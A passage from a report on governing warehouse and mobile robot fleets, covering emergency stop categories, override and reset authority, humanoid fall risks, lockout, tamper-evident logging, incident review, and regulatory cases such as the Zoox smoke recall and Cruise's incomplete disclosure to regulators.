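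Aviation's list avoids much of this conflict because specialists decide in advance which faults are tolerable, so airline staff can apply that decision immediately. Robot sites could work the same way. A site manager could tighten any rule immediately, but could loosen one only by using an exception on the approved list. Any other request to loosen a rule would go to the fleet's safety manager, who should speak to someone in the aisle before deciding. The integrator or manufacturer that calculated the safety scanner's settings should also have to agree to any change to them.

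The list won't cover everything, and some faults will appear overnight, when nobody on the central team is awake. The site can then park the robot until somebody answers. Having four of 50 robots out of service for a night does little harm, but if it happens often, the list is too short.

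## How are robots stopped or overridden in an emergency?

When a robot is about to hit someone, there is no time to ask for approval, so engineers have to decide in advance how it will stop, and the operator has to decide who may stop it and who may restart it. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while the safety-related control system triggers a protective stop automatically. An override is any human command that takes precedence over the robot's software. The simplest override is an emergency stop. Ordering a robot past an obstacle it has refused to pass is riskier.

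### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the American standard NFPA 79 also uses (Control Design, *how machines stop in emergency situations*). *Stop Categories* and the *Glossary*, both from the robot maker Universal Robots, describe their effect on a robot arm.

| Category | What the machine does | Effect on a robot arm | Allowed as an emergency stop |
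|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path | Yes |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts power | The arm follows its path until it stands still | Yes |
| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps power on | The arm follows its path, then stands still under power | No |

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest working parts. Universal Robots uses it when an arm exceeds a safety limit or part of the safety system has failed. The jolt from a category 0 stop could throw a tall load off a mobile robot. A category 1 stop is gentler, but it works only if the motors and their controller can still brake. ABB's *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, from an arm controller manual, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors slow the arm and the controller removes power after about one second.

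A category 2 stop may not be used as an emergency stop, but it can be used as a protective stop. ISO 10218, the standard for robot arms, allows an arm to stand still under power as long as the safety system monitors it and cuts the power if it moves. This suits a robot that only has to wait for someone to walk past. The sensor maker wenglor states in *Stop Category* that category 2 may not be used in the event of danger, which is too broad because it also rules out these protective stops.

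ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015) sets the requirements for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger one. The stop must work at all times and override every other function, without impairing protective functions such as the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and start commands have no effect until then. Resetting it must not start the machine, which needs a separate command to start again.

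ISO also forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. A warehouse can't justify a weak scanner by putting a red button on every robot, because the button helps only if someone notices the danger and reaches it in time. Some equipment may have to keep running during the stop. ISO's example is a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place. A suction gripper has the same problem because it drops the box if its pump stops.

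### What distance does to a remote command

A robot keeps moving while the stop command travels and the brakes work. The formula used earlier, *d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), gives the total stopping distance. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and decelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared travels 0.75 metres while braking. Every second of delay adds 1.5 metres. The delays below are assumptions, and an operator should measure its own.

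| Source of the command | Delay | Distance to a standstill |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner on the robot | 0.3 seconds | 1.2 metres |
| Wireless stop button on site | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 metres |
| Command over a slow network | 2 seconds | 3.75 metres |
| The same command, if the person sending it takes a second to react | 3 seconds | 5.25 metres |

If a worker steps out two metres ahead of the robot, the scanner can stop it in time, and so can the wireless button if somebody presses it immediately. A command sent over the slow network can't, even with better brakes, because the robot travels three metres before receiving it.

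A remote command therefore can't replace the protective stop or the button on the robot. It is useful when a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter, such as when a supervisor wants to keep more robots out of an aisle after a spill, or park every robot that runs a suspect version before a rollback. Remote commands are also less risky at low speed, since a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second with a two-second delay stops within 0.63 metres.

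A stop command may also never arrive. To deal with this, wireless emergency stops send a signal continuously, and the robot stops if it receives nothing for, say, half a second. FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* advertises a wearable version that sends commands certified to SIL 3, a safety integrity level that means, for a function in continuous use, an average of less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. An ordinary message from the fleet manager has no such rating. But a lost signal that stops the robot counts as a safe failure, which the certification doesn't limit, so robots with a certified stop could still halt many times a day in a warehouse with poor reception.

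### One robot, one zone or the whole fleet

ISO uses the term "span of control" for the machinery that an emergency stop button covers. The span normally includes the whole machine, but designers may divide it where stopping all linked machinery "could create additional hazards or unnecessarily affect production". They have to consider what a person can see from the button, and the button's marking should make clear what the button stops.

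These rules suit fixed machines better than mobile robots. A button beside a conveyor always stops the same conveyor, but the robots near a loading dock change from minute to minute. Fleet management software tracks their approximate positions, but its map may be a few seconds out of date, and it usually isn't a certified safety system. A zone button should therefore stop robots in a wider area than its label shows, because stopping a robot that has just left the zone does little harm.

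Stopping every robot in a warehouse creates new hazards. Robots may stop in front of fire exits, on ramps, halfway into a trailer or with a pallet raised. Suppose each of the 50 robots at one of the hypothetical operator's warehouses spends 2 per cent of its time in front of an exit. If their positions are independent, stopping them all at a random moment would block at least one exit about 64 per cent of the time. Stopping ten would do so about 18 per cent of the time, and stopping one 2 per cent.

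ISO requires that people be able to press an emergency stop without first considering the consequences. A button that stops 50 robots in place doesn't meet this requirement if the robots could block an exit. A better default for the whole warehouse is a managed halt, in which the fleet manager stops assigning work and the robots move clear of exits and ramps before parking. Their scanners and emergency buttons stay active throughout. The fire alarm could trigger the same procedure.

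A managed halt works only if the robots still follow commands. If an attacker controls the fleet manager, or a bad update makes robots drive erratically, commanding them to park could make matters worse. The site then needs an immediate stop through the certified channel, and staff have to clear the exits by hand. Shift managers should practise both procedures, since they will have to choose between them quickly.

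Fleets can also stall without anyone ordering them to. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. In a smaller example, four robots stopped together in the 96-robot run described earlier.

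Waymo's procedure worked for single cars but not for hundreds with the same problem at once. Warehouses face a similar queue after an emergency stop, because somebody has to inspect each robot before resetting it. If an inspection takes three minutes, two people need 75 minutes to release 50 robots. At 20 tasks an hour per robot, the site would lose about 650 tasks. For emergency stop buttons on the robots, ISO's rules don't allow the remote reset that managers will be tempted to ask for, because a person has to release the button that was pressed. A managed halt avoids most of the queue because it doesn't trigger these emergency stops.

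### Humanoids fall when the power goes

A wheeled robot is normally safe when it is standing still with the brakes on and the power off, but a humanoid on two legs stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance. A study group at the engineering association IEEE concludes that a humanoid is not necessarily safe even with every joint braked and the power off, and that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*).

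The group counted more than 160 humanoid models, averaging 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid, uniform rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. This is only a rough guide, because a real humanoid would bend as it fell, but it shows why a category 0 stop next to a person could cause the injury it was meant to prevent.

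In the study's chapter on classification, Beiter, DeHart and colleagues suggest grouping robots, including humanoids, by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to every component ends immediately |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | The robot curls up to endanger a smaller area, wherever people are |
| 3 | The robot checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position |
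| 3-1 | As level 3, with enough reserve power in the joints to do so after the main supply fails |
| 4 | The robot always moves so that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone nearby |

The group offers these levels as examples for future committees. Robots at higher levels are more capable but not always more reliable. A robot at level 3 has to see, plan and move correctly just after something has gone wrong, whereas curling up requires no knowledge of the surroundings.

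A category 1 stop has the same weakness on a humanoid. If the controlled braking fails on a wheeled robot, mechanical brakes can still hold it. A humanoid needs its sensors, balance software and leg motors to reach a stable position, and a fault in one of those may be the reason for the stop. The robot may also hit someone as it steps or swings an arm to keep its balance. Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards. The study group considers this hard to apply to a robot that has to keep moving to stop.

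Distance is the simplest protection. For example, the group describes a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction of travel. When a person approaches the zone, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and stands almost motionless. If a robot is 163 centimetres tall and needs one second to plant its feet, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 1.6 metres in that time, so the robot would have to detect them from more than 3.2 metres away. The group explicitly doesn't recommend this radius as a requirement.

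No published international safety standard yet covers robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO is developing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots of this kind. According to ISO's page on the standard, consultation on the committee draft has begun. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not homes or shops. A planned second part will cover installing these robots for a particular application. Novanta, a supplier and member of the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028.

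The standard's writers must decide how specific to make it. Novanta wants it to define safety outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers, so that it doesn't hold back new designs. The IEEE group wants measurable thresholds, and argues that current standards are already too loose because they set no target for how reliably a robot must detect people. The group has the better case on stopping, since a buyer can't compare two humanoids if each maker decides what counts as stable enough. The two positions are compatible if the standard sets a maximum rate of falls in a specified test and lets manufacturers choose how to meet it.

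### What Agility says about Digit

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier design for its humanoid robot, Digit. The company first relied on a remote emergency stop, then added a safety controller outside the robot. The design followed the usual rule for wireless stops, which is to cut power when the signal is lost. This created a new hazard, because Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed.

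Agility says it then put a safety controller on board, gave site staff a control pendant and added a category 1 stop. During this stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby, so every Digit it had deployed worked behind barriers.

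Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and says it can work near people without barriers. According to the company, the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, stops or sits down to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible warnings before it moves (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a person stop a robot and on sensing beyond the robot's own. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

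Sitting down is sensible because a seated robot falls a shorter distance if it loses power. But these claims come from the company and include no rate of falls or missed detections. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how safely Digit 5 will stop beside a person. Claims Journal reports that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled machines. An operator buying Digit 5 should ask how often it fell during category 1 stops, including stops with its maximum load.

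### Who may stop and who may resume

As with software versions, many people should be able to stop a robot, but only a few should be able to let it resume. The rules for the hypothetical fleet might look like this.

| Action | Who may do it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one robot or one zone | Anyone present, including temporary staff and visitors | None |
| Halt one warehouse | Shift manager or site manager | Explains the reason afterwards |
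| Halt the whole fleet | The fleet's safety manager or a deputy on call | Tells every site at once |
| Reset an emergency stop | A trained person at the robot | Has inspected the robot and checked that nobody is within reach |
| Resume after an injury or an unexplained movement | Safety manager and site manager together | The cause is known, or the robots have returned to an earlier version |
| Order a robot past a refusal | A trained supervisor who can see the whole path | One robot, at low speed, for a few minutes |
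| Switch off a protective stop | Nobody while the robot is in service | None |

Workers need to know that they won't be punished for stopping a robot that turns out to be harmless. A five-minute stop loses fewer than two tasks in this fleet. If people stop the same robot several times a week for no apparent reason, it probably moves in a way that frightens them. That is worth fixing even if the scanner would have prevented a collision.

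German law gives workers some of this authority. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employees must be able to act against an immediate, serious danger themselves if they can't reach their supervisor. They may not suffer disadvantage for doing so unless they took unsuitable measures deliberately or through gross negligence. American rules are narrower. OSHA protects workers who refuse a task in good faith because of a real danger of death or serious injury, if there is too little time for an inspection and they have, where possible, asked the employer to remove the danger. That right covers a worker's own task and doesn't clearly extend to stopping a robot in the next aisle. An operator with sites in Ohio and California should therefore put the right to stop a robot in its written policy.

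Whether every worker should be able to halt the whole warehouse is harder to decide. A picker may be the first to notice that several robots are behaving strangely, and finding a manager takes time, but a mistaken halt could block exits or strand loads across the building. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone stop the zone and call the shift manager, who must always be reachable and can halt the rest within a minute or so.

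### Lockout during maintenance

An emergency stop doesn't make a robot safe to repair. ISO states that it doesn't count as protection against unexpected start-up, because someone else could release the button while a technician's hand is inside the drive. For repairs, technicians use lockout, which means disconnecting the energy supply and locking it off.

OSHA's lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires a technician to shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy sources, attach a personal lock, release any stored energy and check that the machine can't start, in that order. Push buttons and other control switches don't count as isolation. On a mobile robot, the technician would lock the battery's disconnect switch and take the robot off its charger, which is a second source of energy. Raised forks have to come down or rest on a support. A humanoid should hang from a hoist or sit in a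 stand before anyone disconnects its battery.

Lockout also protects against changes that arrive over the network. Disconnecting a robot's battery prevents it from restarting to install an update or answer a command from someone at another site, which it may still do if it is only marked "out of service" in the fleet manager.

In a fleet of 50, a technician working on a locked-out robot in an aisle could still be hit by one of the other 49. The fleet manager can block the zone, but some robots can't process zones, and a colleague might unblock it by mistake. The technician should move the robot to a repair area if possible, and otherwise put physical barriers at both ends of the aisle.

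Only the person who attached a lock should normally remove it. OSHA's rule allows the employer to remove it when that person is away, but only under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that the person has left the site, make reasonable efforts to reach them, and make sure they know the lock is gone before they return to work. Unlike an override, a lock never expires, because the machine could then start with someone inside.

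### Ordering a robot past a refusal

Suppose a robot stops in front of loose shrink wrap because its navigation software classifies the wrap as a solid obstacle. A supervisor nearby can see that it is only plastic and may want to order the robot forward. Whether that is acceptable depends on which part of the system stopped the robot.

If the navigation software is blocking the robot, the supervisor can set it to ignore only the plastic while the scanner stays active. If the scanner is blocking the robot, someone should remove the plastic, because overriding the scanner would also remove the protection for people. If the operating policy is blocking the robot, for example through a ban on a narrow aisle, the robot needs a site exception with its own assessment.

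Railways have a similar procedure for a signal stuck at red. On British lines, a driver may pass it only with the signaller's authority, and must then drive slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction. The signaller knows where the other trains are, and the driver can see the track. A robot supervisor could check with the fleet manager that no other robot is due in the aisle, then walk with the robot at 0.3 metres per second. At that speed, and with the scanner's 0.3-second reaction time, the robot could stop within 12 centimetres.

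Every override should end automatically. For example, an override that lets a robot pass some plastic could end when the robot has passed it, when the supervisor lets go of a button, or after five minutes, whichever comes first. The robot should then return to its normal rules and wait if they forbid it to continue. Someone other than the supervisor should review the override by the next working day.

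Anyone must be able to press a stop button without logging in, but access to overrides needs tighter control. At the Bayer plant described earlier, supervisors left the control system logged in under their passwords, so anyone could use it. Leaving access open is harder when supervisors have to hold a personal badge against the robot, especially if the session ends when the badge moves away. A personal badge also identifies who gave the command, which a shared password can't do.

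A person with a valid badge can still misuse overrides to keep work moving regardless of the risk. The fleet manager could count overrides by place as well as by person, and refuse a fourth one at the same spot until the safety manager has investigated. If four supervisors have each ordered robots past the same patch of floor, the cause is probably the map, the lighting or the shrink wrap, and warning the supervisors won't fix any of those.

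## What is logged, and how are incidents reviewed?

Suppose a worker at the operator's Californian warehouse steps through a doorway on the canteen route, one metre ahead of a robot. The robot brakes, but it is travelling at 1.6 metres per second and needs 1.33 metres to stop. The worker jumps back and isn't touched. The robot would have stopped in time at 1.2 metres per second, the site's limit on that route. Finding out why it was going faster depends on what the robot and the fleet manager recorded.

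| Question | What the log must hold | Entry for this event |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Sensor readings, position, speed, commands and stops, each with a time | Person detected at 1 metre, speed 1.6, protective stop |
| On which version? | A link to the robot's version record at that moment | Fleet manager 12, installed the night before |
| Under which rule? | The limit the robot applied and the limit the operator had approved | Applied 1.6, approved 1.2 |
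| On whose authority? | Who approved, installed or overrode something, and why | An installer loaded the standard settings. Nobody approved removing the site's limit |

The last two rows are the easiest to omit because no sensor produces them. Without them, this log would show a robot obeying a valid limit and braking correctly.

Boeing's records had the fourth kind of gap. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without its four bolts. Boeing could not produce a record of the removal, so investigators reconstructed the work from other evidence, including a photograph employees had exchanged.

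### Clocks, buffers and sealed logs

The robot and the fleet manager each have a clock, and an ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. If a supervisor restored the lower limit within a second or two of the near miss, that drift could reverse the order of the two events in the log.

Robots usually correct their clocks over the network. The robot records when it sends a request (*t*₀), the server records when the request arrives (*t*₁) and when the reply leaves (*t*₂), and the robot records when the reply arrives (*t*₃). If messages take equally long in both directions, the robot's clock is behind by ½[(*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₃)]. With readings of 10.000, 10.260, 10.262 and 10.022 seconds, it is 0.25 seconds behind. The messages spent 20 milliseconds in transit, so the estimate is wrong by at most 10 milliseconds. Without the correction, the log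 would misplace a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second by nearly 40 centimetres. Log entries also need serial numbers to preserve their order, since a correction can set a clock back, and sites in Germany and California should log in the same time zone.

Camera and scanner data take up too much space to keep in full. At an assumed 20 megabytes per second, one robot would produce about 1.15 terabytes in a 16-hour day. Robots therefore store the latest data in a buffer that they continually overwrite. An event such as a protective stop, hard braking or an override triggers the robot to save the buffer's contents. In December 2024, NHTSA, the American vehicle-safety regulator, increased the amount of pre-crash data that event recorders in cars must capture from 5 seconds to 20.

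If the scanner doesn't detect the worker, nothing triggers a save until a person reports the near miss, so a 20-second buffer would be too short. A ten-minute buffer would need only 12 gigabytes and give the worker time to find a supervisor. Someone must still save the recording promptly. The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight held two hours of sound, but nobody switched it off in time, and it recorded over the blowout.

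A log is also of little use if people can edit it to hide their mistakes. A common protection is to add to each entry a hash of the entry before it. Changing entry 500 changes its hash, which no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Someone with full access could recalculate every later hash, so the robot should send the latest hash to both the manufacturer and the operator every few minutes. They can compare the log with the hashes they received to detect later changes, but they can't tell whether the robot recorded everything.

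### What the Machinery Regulation requires

EU law will require some of this for new machines from 20 January 2027. Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, a machine must collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software. It must also log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after its sale or first use, and the log must cover five years after each upload. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, a term whose meaning is disputed, its software-based safety systems must also record data on safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for one year.

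Both logs exist "exclusively" to show that the machine complies when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation therefore doesn't clearly give an operator, an injured worker or a works council any right to read them. An operator should secure that right in the purchase contract.

The draft European standard prEN 50742 lists the interventions to record, including changes to safety settings and updates to safety software. Each record must show at least the type of intervention and a timestamp or counter that lets an investigator match it with other events. Only an authorised procedure may delete the log, and the machine must record any deletion. Manufacturers must explain how to read the records, so operators should be able to interpret them without the manufacturer's help.

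The minimum record in the draft standard prEN 50742 doesn't include who made the change or who approved it. The draft also excludes actions that put a machine into a safe state, such as someone stepping into a light curtain. A robot could therefore meet the standard and keep no record of the near miss on the canteen route. It might not record the lost speed limit either, if that limit was set in the fleet manager rather than the safety system.

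One note needs redrafting. It states that the version of the safety software's binaries "does not need to be kept in the tracing log", although the list above it calls for identification by means such as a version number. The committee presumably meant that the log needn't store the program files themselves. The comment period for the draft ended on 27 February 2026, so the committee can still correct the note before publication. The draft doesn't address the user's role or cover machines installed before its publication.

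### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. Without one, they argued, investigators would struggle to find out why a robot had caused an accident, and nobody could then be held properly responsible. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots. It covers sensor data, motor commands and control decisions, and it includes near misses.

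If the recorder has saved the inputs and the version record identifies the exact model, engineers can run that model again on the same images. They can remove the shrink wrap from the picture, or move the person, and see whether the output changes. Although a record of a neural network's decisions doesn't explain them, this test is often enough to find a fix, even if nobody can interpret the weights.

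No law appears to require an ethical black box on warehouse robots, and the draft remains a proposal. The EU does require event data recorders in new cars. Carmakers need approval before they can sell a model, which gives regulators an obvious point at which to demand a recorder. Most makers of mobile robots, by contrast, assess their own products.

### How aviation learns from accidents

Recorders are useful in aviation partly because the investigators who read them have no role in punishing anyone. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the NTSB is separate from the FAA, which regulates airlines, and the law bars the NTSB's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages.

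Separation also lets investigators criticise the regulator, which would find it harder to criticise itself. In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) wrote to NHTSA about fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving cars in hands-free mode. It identified insufficient federal oversight of partial driving automation as one of the safety issues.

Most errors cause no accident, so aviation also collects confidential reports. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send them to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. NASA is a good recipient because it cannot take away a pilot's licence. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

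The NTSB can only recommend changes, which become binding when the FAA adopts them, for example in an airworthiness directive. Regulators can act before the final report. They ordered the A320 rollback less than a month after the JetBlue incident.

No agency investigates warehouse robot accidents the way the NTSB investigates aviation accidents. OSHA investigates workplace accidents, but its inspectors look for violations, so an employer has reason to say as little as possible. An operator can copy part of the aviation system by keeping reviewers separate from line managers and promising not to punish people for honest reports.

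### What the reporting rules miss

American law requires reports of injuries at work and of crashes on the road. The near miss on the canteen route was neither.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Near miss in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal OSHA | A death; a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | Not covered |
| California's workplace rules | A death or serious injury | Immediately, normally within 8 hours | Not covered |
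| NHTSA's order on automated vehicles | Crashes on public roads | 5 days if serious; otherwise the 15th of the next month | Not covered |
| NHTSA's 2025 exemption for Zoox | Any situation in which a vehicle put someone's safety at risk | 1 business day for a crash or injury, 5 for the rest | Would be covered if it happened to one of these vehicles |

OSHA also requires most larger employers to log injuries that need more than first aid, but not incidents that only frighten someone. German employers must report an accident to their insurer if it keeps someone off work for more than three days. At the rate assumed earlier of one dangerous movement per 10,000 robot-hours, the 300 robots would make about 175 a year. If none of these hurt anyone, the operator would not have to disclose them.

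NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which covers automated vehicles, defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. It applies if the automated system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash. A company has to report even if it hasn't verified the facts, so it can't wait for its own inquiry to finish. But it doesn't have to report how many vehicles it runs or how far they drive, so the published data can't show which company's vehicles crash more often per mile, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges.

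Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had wider duties because its vehicles have no steering wheel and needed an exemption from federal standards. In its exemption letter, NHTSA (2025) required Zoox to give notice whenever a vehicle was stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help. Monthly reports had to list hard braking, unplanned help from remote staff and connection losses longer than 15 seconds, with the software version for each event. Zoox had to keep video of these events for at least four months. A robot operator could adopt most of this list unchanged.

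### From a smoky street to a recall

On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote employee guided it backwards, and first responders then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) mentions no impact and no injuries, so NHTSA would probably not have learned of the event through the crash order alone. Zoox reported it on 25 June under the exemption programme.

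The 2025 letter had barred the vehicles it covered from operating in heavy smoke, except temporarily to react safely to something unexpected. But the software could not always detect heavy smoke, so the vehicles could not reliably follow the rule. Robot operators can make the same mistake by writing a rule about wet floors for robots that can't recognise water.

Zoox searched for similar events and found none. Its safety committee decided on 7 July to recall the software on all 105 vehicles, and the company filed its report the next day. As an interim measure, it strengthened its precautions against driving near active fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the event, it released an update that improved smoke detection. Zoox then amended its report to record the fix.

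Recalling a whole fleet's software after one harmless event is a good standard for others. But the interim measure came late. According to the amended report, Zoox introduced it after the recall decision, which came 17 days after the event. Until then, the fleet had only the precautions that had already failed once. Both filings also leave the cause field blank and identify the software only as releases since 23 April, so an outsider can't tell whether an older version handled smoke better and therefore whether a rollback would have helped.

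On 8 July, the day of the first filing, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles, not only Zoox, about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It said emergency scenes were not rare edge cases and announced meetings by the end of the month. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Shepardson, 2026) cites local reports of a similar incident in May, when a Waymo vehicle in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building.

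The letter threatened enforcement but set no technical requirement or deadline for a fix. NHTSA aims to finish binding standards for how automated vehicles behave before the current presidential term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. Roy, of Reuters, writes that the Zoox recall followed the letter, but Zoox had decided on it the day before. NHTSA may still have influenced the decision, because it had been discussing the event with Zoox since June.

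NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), also requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. On 30 July, the agency cleared Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles commercially in each of the next two years, with extra reporting duties. Under the exemption notice (NHTSA, 2026), operating authorisations can expand as the technology matures, and the agency can withdraw the exemption, which gives Zoox a commercial reason to keep reporting properly.

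This loop was unusually short because Zoox makes, owns and operates its vehicles. In a warehouse, the operator would see the event, the manufacturer would have to develop the fix, and no agency would write to the manufacturer's competitors.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a good recording of a crash but still failed to disclose what had happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

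Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played the video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that poor internet connections had probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging didn't mention it, and Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November. In 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty. It later admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

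The worst part of this event came after the first stop. A robot should therefore keep recording until someone has parked or isolated it, and the investigator should receive the file itself. Someone who has watched the whole recording should also write an account that starts with the most serious thing the recording shows, because playing the video for officials and hoping they notice does not count as disclosure.

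### A review from first report to closed action

A review procedure for the hypothetical fleet could have seven steps. Its internal deadlines are proposals, but legal deadlines, such as OSHA's eight-hour deadline, apply regardless.

| Step | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the area safe, park the robot and save its recording | Shift manager | Immediately |
| 2. Write down what people saw, without assigning blame | Anyone involved | End of the shift |
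| 3. Check legal reporting duties; alert the other sites and the manufacturer | Fleet's safety manager | As the law requires, and within 24 hours |
| 4. Reconstruct the event from logs, interviews and a replay | A reviewer who didn't approve the change | 5 working days |
| 5. Choose actions, each with an owner and a date | Safety manager and site manager | 10 working days |
| 6. Reply whether the finding applies at each site | Every site manager | 10 working days |
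| 7. Test that the actions work, then close the review | Someone who didn't carry them out | 30 days |

The same day, the shift manager would close the doorway on the canteen route or keep robots off the route. The reviewer would then find that the upgrade to fleet manager 12 had erased the site's speed limit. The installer had followed the written instructions, which didn't mention site exceptions. If the review ended with "installer error", the operator might retrain only that installer, and the upgrade could erase another limit at the next warehouse.

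The safety manager's alert should state the condition to look for as well as describe the accident. If it reads "Fleet manager 12 may delete local speed limits", managers of sites already on version 12 know to check their limits today, and the rest know to export theirs before upgrading. A manager in Ohio couldn't act on "Near miss in California" alone. Each manager replies "applies", "doesn't apply" or "fixed", with evidence, and the review stays open until all six have answered. The manufacturer should do the same for its other customers, without naming the warehouse where the near miss occurred.

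To close the review, someone drives a robot along the route and measures its speed, as after any update.

The operator can't investigate every stop this thoroughly. If each robot made two protective stops a day, the fleet would make 600. Software can rank the stops by their margin, which is the distance to the person at detection minus the robot's stopping distance. The near miss had a margin of 1 − 1.33, or −0.33 metres. The operator might fully review every stop with a margin below 0.2 metres and a random sample of the rest. The operator should also review every report from a worker, because the software can't rank an incident in which the scanner failed to detect the person.

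### Surveillance, secrecy and lawsuits

Fifty robots with cameras can record almost everything the staff do. A manager could use footage saved after a near miss to find out who takes long breaks, and workers who expect that will stop reporting near misses. It helps to save only the minutes around an event and to blur faces before the footage leaves the site. The log must still name the people who approved a change or overrode a robot, to show who authorized each action, but people who merely walked past needn't be identifiable. The operator should also promise in writing not to use these recordings for discipline, except in cases of deliberate harm or falsified records. In Germany, the works council will probably have to agree to the terms.

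Manufacturers worry more about competitors. NHTSA lets companies ask it to keep three fields of a crash report from the public: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. A narrative may contain secrets, but a version number reveals almost nothing about how software works. Robot manufacturers should disclose at least the version, the conditions and the type of failure to every customer running the same software, and keep source code and training data private.

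Lawyers may advise an operator to write down as little as possible, because an injured worker's lawyer can obtain internal reviews and quote them in court. This concern is serious in the United States, where a warehouse review has no general protection like that of an NTSB report. In federal court, however, a plaintiff can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence, although the review that led to it may still be admissible.

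Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer that has deleted its logs could therefore lose a case it might have won by producing them.

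## How can the governance itself be tested?

The operator discovered the lost speed limit on the canteen route only because a robot nearly hit someone. The operator had a change procedure, but nobody knew it had a gap. French and Steel (2017), in *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture*, write that a good accident investigator wants to understand how a company's safety system was supposed to control a risk and how that control failed. An operator can look for such failures before an accident by pressing stop buttons, rehearsing rollbacks and deliberately submitting faulty change requests.

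Robotics has few established ways to test governance. According to *ROBOGATE* (2026), a paper on finding failures in robot control models, even a hard pass-or-fail check before release has "no established equivalent in robotics", although it is standard for ordinary software.

### A benchmark for governance

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose scoring whether people can govern a robot, as well as whether it finishes its task. They define seven dimensions and test most of them in a simulator of household rooms.

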